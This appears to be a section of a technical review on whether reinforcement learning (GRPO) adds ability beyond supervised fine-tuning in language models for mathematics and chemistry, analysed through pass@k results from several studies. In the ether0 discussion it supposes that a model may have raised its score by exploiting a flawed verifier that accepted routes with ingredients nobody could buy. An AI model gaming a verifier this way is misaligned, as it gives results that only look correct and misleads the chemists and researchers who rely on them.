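| General science | 4 billion parameters, SFT on another model's answers | Binary, from a language model | 2.0, or 2.4 over more SFT | Same questions, but not the same compute |
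| Inorganic crystals | 8 billion parameters, SFT on explanations | Exact match | 20.3, 23.7 and 9.8 | Same questions, but no extra SFT |
| Quantum circuits | 8 billion parameters, two different kinds of SFT | Binary, for format and closeness | −0.02 to −0.03 in overlap on familiar sizes, +0.05 to +0.18 on larger ones | No |
| Molecules with a target logP | 4 billion parameters, SFT on typical molecules | Partial credit for near misses | 46.5 | Same model before and after, but SFT didn't aim at the target |
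| Organic chemistry (ether0) | 24 billion parameters, brief SFT that included wrong answers | Mostly binary | A significant rise on every task | No, SFT mainly taught reasoning and format |
| Physics research | 320 billion parameters, a finished open model | Programmatic tests | 5.6 and 5.2 over the starting model | No, different test conditions and no SFT version |

The gains were largest where SFT had not taught the model to produce the kind of answer that was later rewarded. LLMol's SFT examples were mostly molecules outside the target range, and many of ether0's first SFT examples had wrong answers. GRPO added little when SFT had already used answers to the same kind of question. Those answers were perfect in the fault diagnosis study and came from another small model in the general science study. Some of this pattern comes from how the studies were designed, because weak SFT leaves more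 for any later training to add.

The crystal study is the best evidence that the gain can be large even after SFT on the same questions. Its model answered about half of the questions correctly and chose from only three or four options, so its groups often contained both right and wrong answers. For the 7-billion-parameter chemistry model described earlier, GRPO added 34 points when the model chose a reaction's name from ten options but only 5 when it had to write the product. Having few options may therefore help GRPO, although neither study tested this directly.

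The difficulty of the training questions made a smaller difference. In Hu and colleagues' study, models trained with GRPO on hard questions scored 0.9 points higher on average than models trained with GRPO on random ones. When they ran GRPO on each level of difficulty separately, the SFT model's performance gradually declined except when it trained on the two hardest levels, presumably because it had already learned most of what it could from the easier questions.

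Sagtani and Garg recommend that developers first pay for good examples if these are reasonably cheap, then scale up reinforcement learning only if it beats the SFT model on held-out questions. This makes sense when a task generator supplies perfect answers, but many scientific tasks have a verifier and few worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 was hardly ever right on many of ether0's tasks, and most of the correct examples for the merged model came from the GRPO specialists, so Narayanan and colleagues were also using reinforcement learning to produce good examples for SFT.

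## Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean several things. The model may give right answers more often to questions it already answered occasionally. It may answer questions that the starting model never got right. It may also have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar questions better than what SFT would have taught it. The accuracy gains described so far are good evidence that right answers become more frequent, but they don't show whether the model can do anything new.

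### Counting questions solved in many attempts

Researchers give both models many attempts at each question to tell whether training added new ability or only made success more frequent. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

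Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of answering one question correctly in a single attempt (pass@1) from 5 to 60 per cent. Its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 100 attempts (pass@100) hardly changes, because it was already 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. Suppose that on a second question, pass@1 falls from 2 per cent to 0, so pass@100 falls from 87 per cent to 0. Averaged over the two questions, pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 30 per cent, while pass@100 falls from 93 to 50 per cent.

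In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c right ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one right answer. With one right answer among four, three of the six pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

It is hard to show that a model never solves a question. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts still has an 8 per cent chance of failing all of 256 attempts. Language models also give every token some probability, so no answer is impossible. "New ability" can therefore only mean that the trained model regularly solves questions that the starting model failed in all of some large number of attempts.

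Pass@k is also uninformative when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99 per cent.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Llama and Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions that other groups had trained from them without SFT. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

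Yue and colleagues also used GRPO themselves to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems, with eight answers per problem. They tested it on 821 other problems. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The choice of algorithm may also matter. In a comparison of six algorithms, apparently at the 150-step stage, PPO and two others kept pass@256 equal to or slightly above the base model's.

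The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. Their evidence is that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, which means they were quite probable under that model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, the same average that SFT minimises.

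The perplexities come from only two problems, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives three of them a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1. The perplexity rises by only 2 per cent, but the whole answer becomes a billion times less probable. The comparisons of solved problems are therefore stronger evidence than the perplexities.

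Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the sample is again tiny. Mang and colleagues found far more unsound reasoning in their own model when they gave it 1,024 attempts per problem.

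By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The training examples contained solutions that the smaller model would rarely have sampled itself.

### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls. If it gains 20 questions and loses 40, the score shows only the net loss. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked gains and losses separately while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number that it had solved became unsolvable, and these losses accumulated. Some of the apparent gains could be sampling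 luck, since a second set of 256 attempts can succeed where the first failed.

Yuan and colleagues blame the losses on continued training with problems the model can already solve. Raising the success rate on one problem from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent raises its pass@256 from 23 to 40 per cent. Raising it from 12.5 to 100 per cent adds less than a trillionth of a percentage point, but ordinary training keeps updating the model on problems it already solves once in eight attempts. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

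To test this explanation, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems, because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which would leave every answer at zero. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so the updates pushed the model away from what it had already tried. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is better evidence of new ability than the tracking, because the total number of problems solved within 256 attempts went up.

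The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much another improvement should add to pass@k. With the settings used, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 if none of its eight answers is right, 2.1 if one is, 0.19 if three are, and 0 if four or more are. The table compares BBG with GRPO.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
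|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG slightly lowers first-attempt accuracy but maintains or increases the number of problems the model can solve given many attempts. The AIME gain is smaller than it looks, at three of 30 problems. BBG also reduces the reward for right answers to 0.3, so the results can't be attributed to the weights alone.

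*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines the problems most at risk, which the base model solves roughly 0.2 to 10 per cent of the time. An ideal update that multiplied the weight of every right answer by m would help with these problems too, raising the success rate from p to mp/(mp + 1 − p). With m at 100, a success rate of 2 per cent would become 67 per cent. But real training samples only a few answers at a time, and most groups for these problems contain no right answer and give no signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and can wipe out the rare right answer before the policy samples it.

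Zhou's remedy is to have the base model answer each problem eight times. If all eight answers are wrong, training replaces the usual reward with a penalty for drifting from the base model on that problem. Across three training runs on mathematics, this improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts compared with GRPO.

The two remedies treat the hardest problems in nearly opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues concentrate training on problems for which the model produced no right answers, while Zhou protects the model from changing on them. Both approaches worked on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the losses probably come from how updates on different problems interact. Stopping training early is simpler than either. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.4 per cent after 5 passes and 73.7 per cent after 20, though pass@1 was 2.2 points lower with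 the earlier stop.

### When better steps look like a new ability

When a solution takes many steps, it is hard to tell whether training has given a model a new ability or only made it succeed more often. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and each succeeds independently 60 per cent of the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 36 per cent of the time. Users can now get a solution within a few attempts, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

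This may reconcile some of the conflicting results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing which outputs the model tends to produce, while leaving its internal representation of errors largely unchanged. Such a model could still solve longer problems than before. Synthesis planning has the same structure, since a route fails if any one reaction fails.

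The main argument that reinforcement learning creates new ability comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise it as showing that prolonged training can uncover strategies the base model couldn't reach. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues, who counted an answer as right only if its reasoning was sound and found that RLVR extended the base model's ability.

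Repetition may explain why ProRL seems to contradict the steady decline that Yue and colleagues saw as training went on. Yue and colleagues went through the same 2,000 mathematics problems about 29 times, and Yuan and colleagues used their problems 20 times. Repetition on a narrow set may sharpen habits that a longer run on varied tasks would extend. A long run also has more chances to find rare answers. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, 800 attempts over the whole run have about an 8 per cent chance of including a success. Across 1,000 such problems, the model would solve about 77 at least once. Learning from those successes could help it solve the rest.

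*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar compromise, in which reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. The survey also cites a proof that one family of reinforcement learning algorithms can't make progress if the base model never generates a right answer. A success rate of exactly zero is rare, so progress usually depends on whether the training run samples enough answers to find a right one.

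### What ether0's start from zero shows

The closest evidence from chemistry is the early retrosynthesis run by Narayanan and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from zero without SFT. They present it as an example of reinforcement learning discovering new behaviour. The run shows that a model can acquire a useful skill without worked examples.

The starting model may have been capable of right answers even though it scored zero. GRPO needs a passing answer to start learning, so the model must have produced right answers at some point in the run. If it succeeded once in 2,000 attempts, it would score zero on a 100-question test about 95 per cent of the time. But at 384 answers per step, the number used in the later retrosynthesis specialist's run, it would still produce a right answer about once every five steps.

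Some of the initial failures may also have been due to formatting, because a model that doesn't yet write reactions in the required format scores zero even if it knows suitable ingredients. The early verifiers for this task accepted routes with ingredients that nobody could buy. If this run used one of those verifiers, part of the rise could come from the model exploiting that flaw.

Narayanan and colleagues don't report pass@k for the starting model. To test for new ability, they could teach that model only the format, sample several thousand answers from it for each of a hundred questions, and grade them with the final verifier. The case for new ability would be much stronger if the trained model regularly solved questions that the starting model never solved in those samples.

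The result doesn't carry over to every chemistry task, either. Bran and colleagues' base model never learned to predict reactions from GRPO alone, which is what their idea of latent solvability would suggest, though it might have learned with a longer run.

### Whether SFT only memorizes

Reinforcement learning could help a model cope when problems change, even if it doesn't help the model solve anything new on familiar kinds of problem. Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued for this benefit in a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In their experiments, models trained only with SFT did well on tasks like the training examples but often failed when the rules or images changed. Models that received reinforcement learning after SFT adapted better.

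In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and traced it to the training examples. One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on correct moves solved 98 per cent of familiar puzzles. When the prompt replaced the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" with numbers, the model solved none.

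To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the numbers in the prompt but scored the model as if the old commands still applied. Scored this way, it solved 93 per cent. The model could still play the game but was ignoring the new instructions, because the instructions had never varied during training.

They then used random words as commands, with a different set for each example. They also tried examples that included reasoning. The other task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king counted as 10. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

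| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, familiar | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 29 |
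| Short SFT, then GRPO | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Training on varied instructions taught the model to follow new ones but didn't help it with harder puzzles, for which it needed examples with reasoning. Using both beat GRPO in every column here, although GRPO did better on the five-card game with a Llama model.

These results refute the idea that SFT can only memorize, but they are weaker evidence about which method is better. Lin and colleagues don't report GRPO with varied instructions, and their GRPO runs may have been weak, since the Llama model reached only 43 per cent on familiar Sokoban puzzles after GRPO. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests. The reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT partly taught what reinforcement learning had found.

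#### Giving SFT as much data

Hou and colleagues asked whether SFT had received less data than GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and language. They built SFT sets of different sizes with answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the model that GRPO had produced. GRPO sampled eight answers to each problem, and the largest SFT sets matched its total number of answers.

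| Training on mathematics | Answers used for SFT | Average on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 |
| GRPO | None | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's answers | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90 per cent GRPO model, 10 per cent Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

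SFT did about as well as GRPO when its training data included enough answers from the GRPO model. Hou and colleagues conclude that the best mixture generalises better, but its lead of 0.6 points is only about one standard error if the two scores are independent, and each method had one training run. The result depends heavily on the source of the answers, since SFT stayed 7 points behind when trained on the same amount of data from Qwen3-14B alone.

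In the largest sets, 71 per cent of the answers were wrong, but Hou and colleagues suggest that these wrong answers still contained useful steps. They also found that training repeatedly on a smaller set, with the same amount of computing, worked less well, so the variety of answers seems to matter. When they removed solutions that used rare methods from the training data, the fine-tuned model used those methods less often on other subjects and got fewer answers right with them.

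Much of the improvement outside mathematics may come from giving answers in a form the test program can read. Four of the twelve benchmarks account for almost 90 per cent of GRPO's gain. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10 per cent. The base model scored 9.2 and the GRPO model 45.7, but the model fine-tuned on the smaller Qwen3-14B set scored 1.1. Differences in knowledge or reasoning can't explain a score that far below chance, which suggests that the program usually found no answer to mark.

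### How far this carries over to science

In Sokoban and the card game, the prompt supplies every rule and fact the model needs. Competition mathematics comes close, since a model that knows the standard theorems can derive the rest. But a scientific question may depend on a measurement that the model has never seen and cannot derive by reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to supply such facts. If a property could take 1,000 equally likely values, the policy would need about 700 guesses for an even chance of finding the right one, and would learn only one fact from it. A single SFT example states the value directly, and looking it up in a database would be better still.

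Hou and colleagues' results on science benchmarks fit this view only loosely. After GRPO on mathematics, the score on HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, stayed at 33.6 per cent, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, went from 42.1 to 42.0 per cent. The score on GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level problems need more reasoning, rose from 22.7 to 30.3 per cent. But random guessing would score 25 per cent on that test, and a gain of about 15 questions out of 198 in one run could be partly luck.

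Much of chemistry lies between isolated facts and pure reasoning. A model that has seen many reactions can infer how a new molecule will behave, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those inferences if some of them are already right. In the study of inorganic crystals, GRPO improved results on crystal families absent from training. This is the best scientific evidence in this report that GRPO's benefits extend beyond the training data, but the study didn't compare GRPO with more SFT, so it can't show that GRPO generalises better than SFT.

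The results from mathematics suggest that, for most scientific tasks, SFT or further pre-training should supply missing knowledge and notation, and reinforcement learning should make the model use them more reliably. Bran and colleagues' results on reaction prediction fit this pattern, since most of the improvement came before GRPO.

Whether the loss of rare right answers matters depends on how a chemist will use the model. If each proposal takes a week to test in the laboratory, success on the first attempt matters far more than success somewhere in 256 attempts. If a program can check proposals quickly, the chemist can sample hundreds, and a model that has lost its rare right answers may be the worse choice. But the program has to be very accurate, because if it accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 256 wrong proposals will pass.
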